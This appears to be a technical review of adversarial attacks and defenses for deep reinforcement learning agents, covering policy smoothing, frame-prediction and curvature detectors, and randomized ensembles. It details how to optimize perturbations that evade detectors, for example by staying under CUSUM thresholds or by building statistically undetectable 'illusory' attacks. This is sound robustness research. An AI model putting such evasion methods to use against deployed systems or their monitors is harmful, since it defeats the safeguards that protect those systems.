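### What the guarantee covers

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, the Atari game Freeway, and a version of Pong that ends after one goal. They trained the agents with noise and calculated each guarantee from 10,000 episodes. In Pong and the pole task, at some attack budgets, the smoothed agent's guaranteed average return against any attacker was higher than the return an undefended agent achieved against an actual attack.

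The guarantee became useless for a full game of Pong, which ends when one player scores 21 goals. The calculation assumes that a perturbation can affect all later rewards, but each round of Pong is almost independent of the one before. To disturb every round, an attacker also needs a total budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Over 21 rounds, *B*/σ rises from 0.5 to 2.3, and a guarantee of 78% drops to 16%. The defender can't compensate by adding more noise, because the agent must still be able to play.

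Because of the same growth, the guarantee does not cover the budgets used in most attacks on robots. If the attacker can change each of Walker2d's 17 readings by up to 0.075 at every step, the total change over 1,000 steps, measured as the square root of the summed squares, can reach 9.8. With σ = 0.2, *B*/σ is then 49 and the guaranteed probability is practically zero. The guarantees that Sun, Gao and Weng calculated for Walker2d cover at most 0.01 per step by the same measure, while this attack uses 0.31. At such budgets, attacks provide the only evidence of how well the defense works.

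### Attacks on smoothed agents

Kumar and colleagues adapted their own attack to the smoothed agents. It averaged the network's action values over 128 noise draws and had access to the earlier noise still in the agent's memory. They write that the attack "does not appear to be successful" and leave open whether the agents are more robust than guaranteed or the attack is weak.

The averaging may explain part of the failure. The attack averages the network's scores and then checks which action has the highest average, whereas the agent picks an action from the scores of one draw. Suppose the harmless action scores 1 on every draw, and the harmful action scores 10 on one draw in ten and 0.2 otherwise. The harmful action has the higher average, 1.18, but the agent takes it only 10% of the time. Kumar and colleagues' attack stops as soon as the average favors the harmful action, to save budget.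 The EOT objective above avoids this error because it averages the consequences after the agent has chosen an action for each draw. Kumar and colleagues mention the mismatch as a possible cause, but they didn't train an adversary on the return of the smoothed agents, which would also avoid it.

Sun, Gao and Weng defended Atari agents with S-DQN, which places a denoiser in front of a trained DQN. At each step, the agent makes several noisy copies of the screen, the network picks an action for each denoised copy, and the agent takes the action with the most votes. Voting makes the agent less random than it would be if it used one noisy copy. If an attack causes the wrong choice on 40% of the copies, an agent that uses one copy errs 40% of the time, but a vote over 101 copies goes wrong only about 2% of the time. If the attack raises the share to 60%, the vote goes wrong about 98% of the time.

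They attacked S-DQN with ordinary PGD and with a noise-aware version that adds fresh noise at every gradient step. They made the same change to PA-AD. Each pixel could change by up to 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, and each score is an average over five episodes.

| Game | No attack | PGD | Noise-aware PGD | PA-AD | Noise-aware PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 18.6 |
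| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 13.0 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over the three games, ordinary PGD reduced the score by 23.6% and noise-aware PGD by 61.8%. On Freeway, the defense looks almost perfect under the ordinary attack but fails under the noise-aware one, which differs only by a term for the noise. The defense held in Pong, where an undefended agent scored −21 under a PGD budget of only 0.01. But the noise-aware attack used one noise draw per gradient step and made the preferred action less likely without aiming for the worst alternative, so a stronger attack may lower the Pong score further.

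The amount of noise mattered a lot. In Pong, S-DQN scored 18.4 under noise-aware PGD with σ = 0.1 and −20.6 with σ = 0.05. On Freeway, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.15 improved the score under attack from 6.6 to 20.2 but lowered the score without an attack from 34.0 to 26.4. Always moving forward scores about 21, so 20.2 is not evidence that the defense works. The same problem affects the older agents in the comparison. Sun, Gao and Weng added noise to these agents only at test time, and three of them scored about 22 on Freeway at nearly every budget, with or without an attack. Like the coin flip, they may have been robust because they hardly responded to what they observed.

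For robots, Sun, Gao and Weng trained PPO policies with noisy observations and set each torque to its median over noisy copies of the observation. Making the attacks noise-aware changed little. On Walker2d, the return was 944 under ordinary SA-RL and 949 under the noise-aware version, which is expected because SA-RL's adversary already averages over the noise. The one-step attacks didn't improve either, perhaps because PPO policies tolerate noise better than DQN agents, so the gradient without noise already points in roughly the right direction.

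Whether the attack was one-step or learned mattered much more. The table compares smoothed policies that had no other robust training with ordinary PPO policies under the same attacks.

| Robot | Policy | No attack | Action-difference | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | ordinary | 4,301 | 2,806 | 551 | 437 | 275 |
| Walker2d | smoothed | 4,552 | 4,386 | 3,203 | 944 | 1,077 |
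| Ant | ordinary | 6,141 | 710 | 338 | −1,555 | −1,817 |
| Ant | smoothed | 5,654 | 4,466 | 1,437 | 871 | 474 |
| Humanoid | ordinary | 4,913 | 1,766 | 1,040 | 3,074 | 153 |
| Humanoid | smoothed | 6,956 | 6,336 | 4,620 | 6,785 | 265 |

Training with noise helped against every attack, but the smoothed Walker2d policy kept 96% of its clean return under the action-difference attack and only 21% under SA-RL. Adding noise only at test time barely helped. The ordinary Ant policy scored −1,817 under PA-AD with or without added noise. Kumar and colleagues also trained with noise, so the test-time result does not evaluate policy smoothing as they proposed it.

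On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, the SA-RL attack barely reduced the smoothed policy's return, while the PA-AD attack reduced it to 265. Averaging over the noise therefore doesn't guarantee that an adversary's training will find the policy's weakness.

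## Can an agent detect an attack that is designed to pass its detector?

A detector leaves the policy as it is and intervenes only when an observation looks suspicious, so it should reduce return only slightly when nobody attacks. Most detectors for image classifiers failed once Carlini and Wagner attacked them directly, but those detectors judged each image on its own. An agent receives a stream of observations, and each one should follow from the earlier ones and from the agent's own actions. An attacker therefore has to fool the policy while keeping the observations consistent. The stream also makes detection harder in one respect, because the detector has to decide at every step and even rare false alarms add up over an episode.

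### Four detectors

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a network to predict the current frame of an Atari game from the previous frames and actions. The policy processes both the predicted frame *s*<sup>pred</sup> and the received frame *ŝ*, and the detector raises an alarm if the resulting action probabilities differ by more than a threshold *h*:

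$$\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid s^{\text{pred}})-\pi(a\mid \hat s)\big|>h$$

If the policy would move a paddle up with probability 0.9 on the predicted frame and 0.1 on the received frame, and down otherwise, the absolute differences in action probabilities sum to 1.6. After an alarm, the agent acts on the predicted frame. Lin and colleagues tested this defense on five games, with a pixel budget of 0.003 and an attacker that knew the policy but not the detector. The detector compared favorably with three detectors adapted from image classification, and the agent still scored well even when the attacker altered a large share of the frames.

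*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector, AD³, that monitors the agent's actions instead of its observations. In episodes without an attack, the chance that an agent picks a given action after a given previous action stays about the same from one episode to the next. An attack disturbs these frequencies, and AD³ measures how far they have drifted. The paper's abstract claims that AD³ detects all known perturbations against policies, but later slides from Aalto University (2023) report that it was not effective in the game Breakout, where it raised many false alarms for two of the agents. The slides recommend combining AD³ with a method for recovering from attacks.

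The curvature test by Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, examines the policy network around the received observation. Let *a*\* be the action the policy prefers at *ŝ*, and let *J*(*x*) = −log π(*a*\*|*x*), which is small when the policy is confident in that action at *x*. The detector takes a small step η in the direction in which *J* should rise and computes

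$$\mathcal L(\hat s)=J(\hat s+\eta)-\big[J(\hat s)+\nabla J(\hat s)\cdot\eta\big]$$

The bracket contains the cost that a straight line would predict. If the prediction is 0.15 and the actual cost is 0.10, the surface curves downward and 𝓛 is −0.05. If the actual cost is also 0.15, the surface is straight and 𝓛 is 0. On clean Atari frames, 𝓛 was mostly negative and varied little, while on altered frames it was clearly larger. The defender records the mean and standard deviation of 𝓛 in a clean run, and the detector raises an alarm when 𝓛 is too many standard deviations from that mean. Each check takes one gradient computation and two evaluations of the network.

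Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen explain the difference by how attacks work. An attacker searches for an observation that minimizes the sum of a cost, which is lower when a wrong action looks better, and the distance from the true state. If the search ends at a local minimum, the cost can't curve downward more strongly than the distance term curves upward, because otherwise the sum could be reduced further. Clean states don't come from such a search, so this limit doesn't apply to them. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen acknowledge that real attacks don't always reach a local minimum, but the measured values fit the prediction.

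*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) protects simulated robots with two recurrent networks, a detector and a denoiser. The detector learned to reproduce clean sequences of sensor readings, and it raises an alarm if any reading differs from its reproduction by more than a threshold. The denoiser replaces the received observation with its estimate of the true one only after an alarm. It learned from stored clean observations altered with action-difference and minimum-Q attacks, so no robot had to fall during training. Without an attack, the defended policies kept at least 91% of their return.

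### A detector that failed without an adaptive attack

Tekgul and colleagues rebuilt the frame-prediction detector and tested it with universal perturbations, which an attacker computes once, in advance, and adds unchanged to the observations at every step. In Pong, with a pixel budget of 0.01, the defended agent kept its perfect score of 21 under the fast gradient sign method, which computes a new perturbation at each step. One universal perturbation reduced its score to −21, the worst possible, and two others reduced it to nearly 0. The detector worked better in Freeway at this budget, with scores of 21 to 26 compared with 32 without an attack. When the budget doubled, one universal perturbation reduced the score to 4.4.

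Tekgul and colleagues did not design these patterns to evade the detector. The patterns probably succeeded because the prediction network receives earlier frames that already contain them. If the network copies the pattern into its prediction, the policy makes the same mistake on the predicted and observed frames, and the detector finds no difference. Lin and colleagues considered an attacker who starts early to corrupt the history, but expected that attacking more steps would make detection easier. They left defense against an adaptive attacker as an open problem. SHIFT-I, the attack that leads an agent through an imaginary episode, also relies on a corrupted history.

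AD³ has a different weakness because it tracks which actions follow one another but not whether they suit the situation. If an attacker makes a Pong agent perform its usual moves a few steps too late, the paddle misses the ball, but how often each action follows another hardly changes.

### The attacker's objective

An attacker who knows about a detector wants to lower the return while keeping the probability of an alarm below some limit. For a one-step attack, the usual method is to add a penalty:

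$$\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;Q\big(s,\pi(\hat s)\big)+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;d(\hat s)-h\big)$$

Here *d* is the detector's score, *h* is its threshold, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero below the threshold because an attacker gains nothing from lowering the score further.

Many attacks penalize the whole score instead, which can make them miss the best undetected perturbation. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the attacker has three options. The last three columns show the return lost minus the penalty, and the attacker picks the highest value.

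| Perturbation | Return lost | Detector score | Whole score, λ = 20 | Whole score, λ = 30 | Only above threshold, λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1.5 | 10 | −5 | 20 |
| B | 22 | 0.9 | 4 | −5 | 22 |
| C | 10 | 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

Of the perturbations that raise no alarm, B does the most damage. If the penalty applies to the whole score, the attacker picks A when λ is below 25, C when λ is between 25 and 33, and no perturbation when λ is above 33. It never picks B, so searching over λ would not help. An evaluator would conclude that the agent can lose only 10 points to an undetected attack, when it can lose 22.

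A learned attacker's reward can be the negative of the agent's reward, minus a fixed penalty for each alarm. If the detector accumulates evidence over time, the attacker also has to track that evidence. The penalty is unnecessary if the simulation includes the consequences of an alarm, because these already affect the return.

### Attacks on the curvature test

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen first tried feature matching, the attack that Tramèr and colleagues had used to break the detector "The Odds are Odd". It alters an observation so that the network gives it the same scores as a clean observation on which the policy prefers another action. The attack again defeated "The Odds are Odd", which caught at most 1.6% of the altered frames at a threshold allowing 1% false alarms, little better than chance. The curvature test still caught 86% to 99%. In three of the six games, it caught feature matching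 more often than an ordinary attack that ignored the detector, so feature matching was a poor test of this defense.

Their second attack targeted the curvature directly. It minimizes

$$c\cdot J(\hat s,\tau)+\lVert\hat s-s\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\mathcal L(\hat s)$$

where the first term favors a wrong action τ, the second keeps the perturbation small, and the third lowers the detector's score. 𝓛 contains the sign of a gradient, which has no useful derivative, so they used BPDA. A variant without the sign, which needed no approximation, did significantly worse. They ran up to 30,000 iterations and searched a grid of learning rates, confidence settings and values of λ. The table shows the share of altered frames that the test caught with 1% false alarms. The ordinary attack is the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has the same objective without the last term.

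| Game | Ordinary attack | Attack that targets the curvature |
|---|---|---|
| RiverRaid | 91% | 65% |
| RoadRunner | 99% | 85% |
| Alien | 95% | 45% |
| Seaquest | 72% | 38% |
| Boxing | 86% | 71% |
| Pong | 85% | 71% |
| Robotank | 71% | 66% |

The average detection rate fell from 86% to 63%. A simpler version of the detector, which adds random noise to the observation and measures how the cost function changes, did worse. Its detection rate was between 10% and 62% against an attack that averaged over 50 noise samples.

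This is a serious evaluation, and the curvature test held up better than most detectors for classifiers, but it is probably weaker than the reported results suggest. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found a trade-off between evading the test and changing the agent's action, and they considered only settings in which the attack lost at most 10% of its impact. An attacker might accept less damage per step to raise fewer alarms. The penalty in their attack also applies to the whole score, as in the example above, so it pushes 𝓛 as low as possible, while the detector raises an alarm when 𝓛 is far from the clean mean in either direction. Penalizing only the distance beyond the threshold would match the detector more closely, but nobody appears to have published such an attack.

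### An adaptive test with implausible results

Xiong and colleagues attacked their defense with four methods, first without and then with knowledge of the defense. The methods were action-difference, minimum-Q, a learned attacker of the SA-RL type, and a planner that searches for harmful actions and then perturbs the observation to induce them. The tests covered ten policies, one trained with PPO and one with TD3 (an algorithm that learns a deterministic policy) for each of five robots. This gives 40 comparisons between an attack that ignores the defense and the same attack adapted to it.

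In the worst case, the adapted attack lowered the return by a further 28%, which Xiong and colleagues describe as reasonable performance. But it lowered the return in only 16 of the 40 comparisons. The return stayed the same in one and rose in the other 23, by as much as 63%. An attacker who knows the defense can still use the attack that ignores it, so these rises show that the adapted attacks failed to find more damaging perturbations that were available.

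The table shows the results for five of the ten policies. The returns under adapted attacks are approximate, calculated from the published percentages.

| Policy | No attack | Lowest return, attacker ignores defense | Lowest return, attacker knows defense | Lowest of all eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,506 | 2,219 | 3,290 | 2,219 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 4,712 | 4,005 | 4,760 | 4,005 |
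| Walker2d, PPO | 3,980 | 1,393 | 1,170 | 1,170 |
| Ant, TD3 | 5,804 | 2,137 | 1,770 | 1,770 |
| Ant, PPO | 5,538 | 1,042 | 1,460 | 1,042 |

The TD3 policy for Walker2d earned about 4,760 under each of the four adapted attacks, slightly more than without an attack, so these attacks did not lower its return. The 28% drop is also relative to a return that the ordinary attack had already lowered. It comes from the TD3 policy for Ant, which earned 3,516 under the ordinary action-difference attack and about 2,530, or 44% of its return without an attack, under the adapted one.

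Xiong and colleagues attribute the rises to the randomness in their networks and to the difficulty of fooling the policy and the detector together. They don't mention using EOT. The objective itself has a more basic problem. The agent uses the denoiser only after an alarm, but the adapted one-step attacks always compute the perturbation for the policy with the denoiser in front of it. An attack that passes the detector reaches the policy directly and was therefore optimized for the wrong input. A consistent attacker would solve two problems and keep the better solution:

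$$\min\Big\{\min_{d(\hat s)\le h}Q\big(s,\pi(\hat s)\big),\;\;\min_{d(\hat s)>h}Q\big(s,\pi(\mathrm{den}(\hat s))\big)\Big\}$$

where den is the denoiser and both searches stay within the budget.

The paper's main text and appendix also conflict on how the attack handles the detector. In the main text, the attack lowers the distance between the detector's input and its reproduction, as evasion requires. In the appendix, it raises the distance between the reproduction and the true observation. The detector's input is within ε of the true observation, so once this second distance exceeds ε + *h*, the detector must raise an alarm. If the code follows the appendix, the attack therefore sets off the detector instead of evading it.

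The learned attacker avoids both problems because Xiong and colleagues trained it against the complete defense. But on five of the ten policies it did worse than an attacker trained without the defense, and on one it did equally well. They describe it as receiving only the current observation, although the detector and the denoiser both have memory. A fairer test would use an attacker that also received the internal states of both and started from the attack trained without the defense. No such test appears to have been published.

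An adaptive test can also go wrong if the defender updates the detector after the attacker has optimized the attack. *PolicyGuard* (2026) detects backdoors, where an attacker has tampered with training so that a policy misbehaves whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears. In its adaptive test, the attacker optimized the trigger to minimize the uncertainty of the statistical model used as the detector. The defender then updated the model before measuring detection. On Breakout, the updated detector reached an AUROC of 0.837. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random attacked case a higher score than a random clean one, and 0.5 corresponds to guessing. *PolicyGuard* attributes this result partly to the trigger overfitting to the old model. That supports updating the detector regularly but doesn't show how well it performs against a trigger optimized for the updated model.

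### How many alarms are too many?

The detection rates above are per frame, but an agent has to act on them over a whole episode. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm on 1% of clean steps and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. A clean episode then contains about 10 false alarms on average. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of a clean episode without any is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000, so an agent that shuts down at the first alarm would almost never finish an episode.

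The defender could have the agent react only after more than 20 alarms in an episode, which happens in fewer than two of 1,000 clean episodes. But an attack on five steps adds at most five alarms to the roughly 10 false ones, for a total of about 15. The agent would miss about 95% of these attacks even if the detector recognized every altered observation, and five steps may be enough to make a robot fall.

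An attacker who partly evades the detector can alter more steps. If the detector caught every altered step, the agent would react in about half of the episodes when the attacker altered 11 steps. At a detection rate of 63%, the average for the curvature test under the adapted attack, the attacker could alter about 17 steps at the same risk. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster because consecutive observations are similar. The number of alarms per episode therefore varies more, and the defender has to set the limit higher.

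Counting alarms within a short window would catch five altered steps in a row, since five false alarms within ten steps are extremely rare if they are independent. The attacker would then space them out. A more refined rule, called CUSUM (cumulative sum), adds up the excess of each score over a reference value *k* and never lets the total fall below zero:

$$G_t=\max\big(0,\;G_{t-1}+d_t-k\big),\qquad\text{alarm if }G_t>H$$

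Suppose *k* is 0.5, *H* is 3, clean steps score 0.2 and altered steps score 1.1. Five altered steps raise *G* to 3.0, which doesn't trigger an alarm, and ten clean steps return it to zero. An attacker who keeps track of *G* can therefore alter a third of all steps indefinitely, choosing those when the agent is most vulnerable. Altering every step would trigger an alarm at the sixth.

Recent papers often report how well their attacks evade detectors, but their measures can be misleading. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) measures stealth by a detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The paper's attack alters the observations of only one agent in a team at a time. Altering fewer observations lowers the F1 score even if each alteration is no harder to recognize. Suppose a detector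 catches 90% of altered steps and raises false alarms on 1% of clean ones. If the attacker alters all 1,000 steps, the F1 score is 0.95. If the attacker alters only ten, the detector catches nine and raises about ten false alarms, so the F1 score falls to 0.62.

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its attack effectively evades two detectors on states from Pong, Seaquest and Qbert. The test used 1,000 altered states from each attack and measured how recognizable they were, but not how many alarms a running agent would raise.

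### Illusory attacks

Every detector so far relies on some particular sign of an attack. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, asked what the best possible detector could do with everything the agent observes and does in an episode. Let ρ<sub>clean</sub> be the probability distribution of these histories without an attack, and ρ<sub>ν</sub> their distribution under the attacker ν. If a detector raises a false alarm with probability α and misses an attack with probability β, then

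$$\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,\rho_\nu\big)$$

The KL divergence on the right measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. Suppose the defender accepts false alarms in 3% of episodes. With a divergence of 1, no detector can catch more than about 69% of the attacked episodes. The limit falls to 17% at 0.1 and 6% at 0.01. At zero, it is 3%, the same as the false alarm rate.

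An illusory attack minimizes the victim's return while keeping this divergence below a chosen limit. If the limit is zero, Franzmeyer and colleagues call the attack perfect. In their one-step example, the starting state is X with probability 1/3 and Y with probability 2/3, and the victim earns 1 on average without an attack. An ordinary attacker always reports the wrong state, which lowers the average return to 0. But the victim then observes X in two thirds of the episodes instead of one third, so it can detect the attack by counting. The perfect illusory attacker always reports Y when the state is X, and reports X half the time when the state is Y. The victim still observes X in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of the episodes, so counting can't detect the attack. The victim earns 1/6 on average, more than under the ordinary attack, because the attacker has to stay hidden.

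The same idea works over many steps. Franzmeyer and colleagues mirrored the starting state of a pole on a cart, so that a pole leaning left appears to lean right. They then used the simulator's physics to calculate each later observation from the false start and the victim's actions. The victim balances an imaginary pole while the real one falls over. A starting state and its mirror image are equally likely, so the false episode is as likely as a true one. The attack reduced the victim's return from 500 to 30.

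The perfect attack has no limit on the size of the perturbation. For attacks within a budget, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained an attacker with dual ascent, which alternates between two updates:

$$\nu\leftarrow\arg\min_\nu\;\mathbb E[R]+\lambda\big(\mathrm{KL}-\kappa\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta_\lambda(\mathrm{KL}-\kappa)\big)$$

*R* is the victim's return, κ is the limit on the divergence and η<sub>λ</sub> is a step size. If the attack is too conspicuous, λ rises and the next attacker focuses more on hiding. If there is room to spare, λ falls and the attacker does more damage. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess the right λ. (The published formula subtracts the penalty, presumably by mistake, since this would reward conspicuous attacks.)

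The divergence is hard to compute for long episodes, so in practice the attacker's objective penalizes the squared difference between each false observation and the one that the clean environment would have produced after the previous false observation and the victim's action. Computing this penalty requires access to the environment's transition function.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the attacks against a detector by Haider and co-authors that learns how the environment normally behaves. They added a CUSUM rule and tuned it to 3% false alarms per episode. The table compares SA-RL with the learned illusory attack, both with a per-step budget of 0.2.

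| Task | Return, no attack | SA-RL: return | SA-RL: episodes detected | Illusory: return | Illusory: episodes detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | 100% | −980 | 3.6% |
| CartPole | 500 | 9.3 | 100% | 11.0 | 3.7% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | 100% | −241 | 0% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | 95.6% | −261 | 1.6% |

The illusory attack did somewhat less damage than SA-RL, especially on HalfCheetah, but still made all four policies useless. SA-RL isn't designed to avoid detection, so its detection rates don't show how well the detector works against attackers who know about it.

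The results don't show that these attacks would pass every detector. On HalfCheetah, the detector raised alarms in 3.1% of clean episodes but in none of the attacked ones, so the attacked episodes looked measurably more normal than the clean ones. Franzmeyer and colleagues had tuned the limit κ to this detector's sensitivity on each task. A defender with an exact copy of the simulator could check whether each observation follows from the previous one and catch small violations that a learned detector misses. The perfect attack would pass even this check, because its false episodes obey the physics exactly, but it would fail if the victim had one sensor that the attacker couldn't alter. Franzmeyer and colleagues also assume that the victim doesn't receive a true reward signal during the attack.

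In a small test, ten graduate students watched a video of a clean system and then judged whether other videos showed the same system. They marked 34% of the clean videos as different, 81% of the videos with an SA-RL attack and 32% of those with an illusory attack. The difference between the clean and illusory videos was not statistically significant. With so few participants and short clips, the test can't rule out that trained observers would do better. The 34% false-alarm rate also suggests that the task was hard even without an attack.

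### After the alarm

An alarm protects the agent only if there is something better to do than follow the policy. Franzmeyer and colleagues modeled this protection by counting the attacker's damage as zero in every episode that the detector flagged. They describe this as a middle ground, since an alarm might lead to anything from no reaction to a shutdown, and they acknowledge that a useful response may not always exist. The assumption is generous in CartPole, where the agent earns one point per step. A return of 9.3 under SA-RL means that the pole fell after about nine steps, so although the detector flagged all of these episodes, the agent would have had only a few steps to react.

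The attacker can also trigger alarms on purpose. Let *U* be the victim's return under the strongest attack that never causes an alarm, and *F* its return if the attacker causes an alarm and keeps attacking. An attacker who knows about the detector can hold the return to min(*U*, *F*) or less. Suppose the walking robot earns 3,000 points without an attack and 400 under attack without a detector. With the detector, undetected attacks lower the return only to 2,000, but after an alarm the robot crouches and waits. An attacker who triggers the alarm at the first step lowers the return to 1,000, which is still more than the 400 it earns without a detector. If crouching under attack instead makes the robot fall and earn 200, the detector has made the agent easier to attack. An evaluation that reports only *U*, or only detection rates, would not show this.

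An agent that continues with a corrected observation avoids the losses caused by stopping, and false alarms do little harm. Xiong and colleagues' least accurate detector flagged about 5% of clean observations as attacks, but the robots kept walking on denoised observations and lost little return. The correction must also withstand the attack, though. Their detectors missed fewer than 4% of the altered observations when the attacker ignored the defense. Even so, the minimum-Q attack reduced the return of the PPO policy for Ant from 5,538 to 1,042, because the denoised observations still led the robot to the wrong actions.

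## Does combining or switching between several policies help?

A designer can give an agent several policies, hoping that a perturbation that disrupts one won't disrupt the others. The agent can use them in three ways. It can run all of them at every step and average their torques or take a vote. It can choose one at random, either at every step or once per episode. Or it can keep one in reserve and switch to it when it detects a possible attack.

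*UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines critics rather than policies. It trains a policy and its adversary with several critics each, because the critics' combined estimates of an action's value fluctuate less than a single critic's. This stabilizes training, but an attacker after deployment faces a single policy, so the ensemble of critics is not a defense at test time.

### What the attacker optimizes

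Let π<sub>1</sub> to π<sub>K</sub> be the policies and ω<sub>k</sub> the weight of policy *k*. Against an agent that averages torques, a one-step attacker solves

$$\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;Q\Big(s,\;\sum_k\omega_k\,\pi_k(\hat s)\Big)$$

An average of fixed networks is also a fixed network, so every attack on a single policy applies to it without changes. A vote has no useful gradient, but the attacker can use BPDA to replace the vote with the average of the action probabilities in the backward pass.

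Voting among several policies makes harmful perturbations rarer, but an attacker can still search for one that works. Suppose each of five policies makes a mistake on 30% of the allowed perturbations, independently of the others. The majority vote is then wrong on 16% of them, and an attacker who tries 20 perturbations at random has a 97% chance of finding at least one that fools the majority.

If the agent draws a new policy at every step, the attacker averages over the draw:

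$$\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\sum_k\omega_k\,Q\big(s,\pi_k(\hat s)\big)$$

This is the EOT objective again, with a list of draws so short that the attacker can compute the average exactly.

If the agent keeps one policy for a whole episode, its actions reveal which one it is. The attacker starts with the belief *b*<sub>k</sub> = ω<sub>k</sub> and updates it after every action *a*:

$$b_k\;\leftarrow\;\frac{b_k\,\pi_k(a\mid\hat s)}{\sum_j b_j\,\pi_j(a\mid\hat s)}$$

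It then uses *b* in place of ω in the objective above. An attacker with a recurrent network can learn to make this inference on its own if it trains against the complete agent.

Against an agent that switches, the attacker minimizes the return of the whole system, including the switching rule *u*:

$$\min_\nu\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi_{k_t}(\cdot\mid\hat s_t),\qquad k_{t+1}=u(k_t,\hat s_t,a_t,r_t)$$

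The memory *m* includes the index *k* of the current policy. The attacker can avoid triggering a switch, or trigger one on purpose if the reserve policy is weaker, just as it can with a detector's alarm.

### Two policies, three attackers

Suppose an agent uses policies A and B with equal probability. Perturbation X lowers A's score by 10 points and doesn't affect B's. Perturbation Y lowers each policy's score by 6 points.

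| Attacker | Perturbation | Loss if A is active | Loss if B is active | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks A alone | X | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Optimizes the average | Y | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Has learned which policy is active | X against A, Y against B | 10 | 6 | 8 |

An evaluator who attacks only A reports a loss of 5, while one who optimizes the average loss reports 6. If the attacker learns from the first few actions that A is active, the loss in that episode is 10.

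The attacker doesn't need to be certain which policy is active, because X does more harm than Y on average once the probability of A exceeds 60%. Suppose A brakes in some harmless situation with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. If the agent brakes there once, the probability that A is active rises from 50% to 80%, and X has an expected loss of 8.

In this example the agent would do better with B alone, which never loses more than 6. Mixing helps only if each policy has a weakness that the other lacks. If a perturbation Z made B lose 10 and A lose nothing, either policy alone would lose 10. An agent that draws a new policy at every step would still lose only 6, because the attacker can't know which one comes next. An agent that draws once per episode would lose 10 as soon as the attacker had identified the policy. But drawing at every step can itself reduce performance, since two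 policies that each walk well may stumble when they alternate in mid-stride.

### What happened to ensembles of classifiers

For image classifiers, a combination of defenses has usually been about as strong as its strongest member. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues examined feature squeezing, a detector by Xu and co-authors. It runs a classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer color levels and a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much. When attackers did not account for the detector, it was right on 99.74% of a test set of handwritten digits.

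He and colleagues attacked each part of the detector separately, then the complete detector. Without a defense, the attack needed an average distortion of 1.38. Reducing the digits to black and white raised this to 3.86, while the best smoothing filter lowered it to 1.29, so smoothing did not make the attack harder. The complete detector was not much harder to fool than color reduction alone. They also combined three detectors designed independently by different groups, and fooled all three with only slightly more distortion than the strongest one required alone. One explanation they offer is that perturbations made for one defense often work against others.

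Choosing between models at random fared worse. Pinot and co-authors trained one classifier adversarially and a second on the first's adversarial examples, then picked one of the two at random for each image. They tested the pair with PGD on the average of the two losses, the usual EOT attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) repeated this test on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* and measured 61.1% accuracy, compared with 45.7% for a single adversarially trained classifier. Their own attack, ARC, reduced the pair's accuracy to 40.7%, below that of the single classifier.

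The averaged loss failed because it can miss perturbations that fool one policy. In the knee sensor example, the true reading is 0.30 and the budget is 0.05. Policy A brakes if its score *u* − 0.34 is positive, and policy B brakes if its score 0.26 − *u* is positive, where *u* is the reading. The average score is −0.04 for every reading, so its gradient is zero and the attack never leaves its starting point. But a reading of 0.35 makes A brake and a reading of 0.25 makes B brake, and either reading succeeds half the time.

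For each classifier in turn, ARC estimates the nearest point at which the label changes and adds a step in that direction to the perturbation so far. It keeps the step only if the expected accuracy doesn't rise. Dbouk and Shanbhag also found evidence that the older objective, the averaged loss, was wrong. Restarting PGD ten times from random points can only increase that loss, yet it raised the measured accuracy from 61.1% to 63.0%. When they used ARC to choose the best probabilities for drawing each classifier, the best choice was to use the adversarially trained one every time.

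Diversity among the classifiers didn't help either. One test used three classifiers that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each withstood about 87% of the perturbations made for the others, but none of those made for itself. A random choice among the three kept 43.4% accuracy against the attack on the averaged loss and 14.9% against ARC. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) later changed ARC to visit the classifiers in random order, so that it does not favor some of them.

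The lesson also applies to policies, with one adjustment. When the defense draws a policy at random, the attack objective already averages the consequences of the actions, so its minimum is the right target. A gradient search may still miss that minimum, for the reason shown in the braking example, so an evaluator should also attack each policy separately, use the results as starting points, and keep the perturbation that lowers the average most.

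### Three tests on policies

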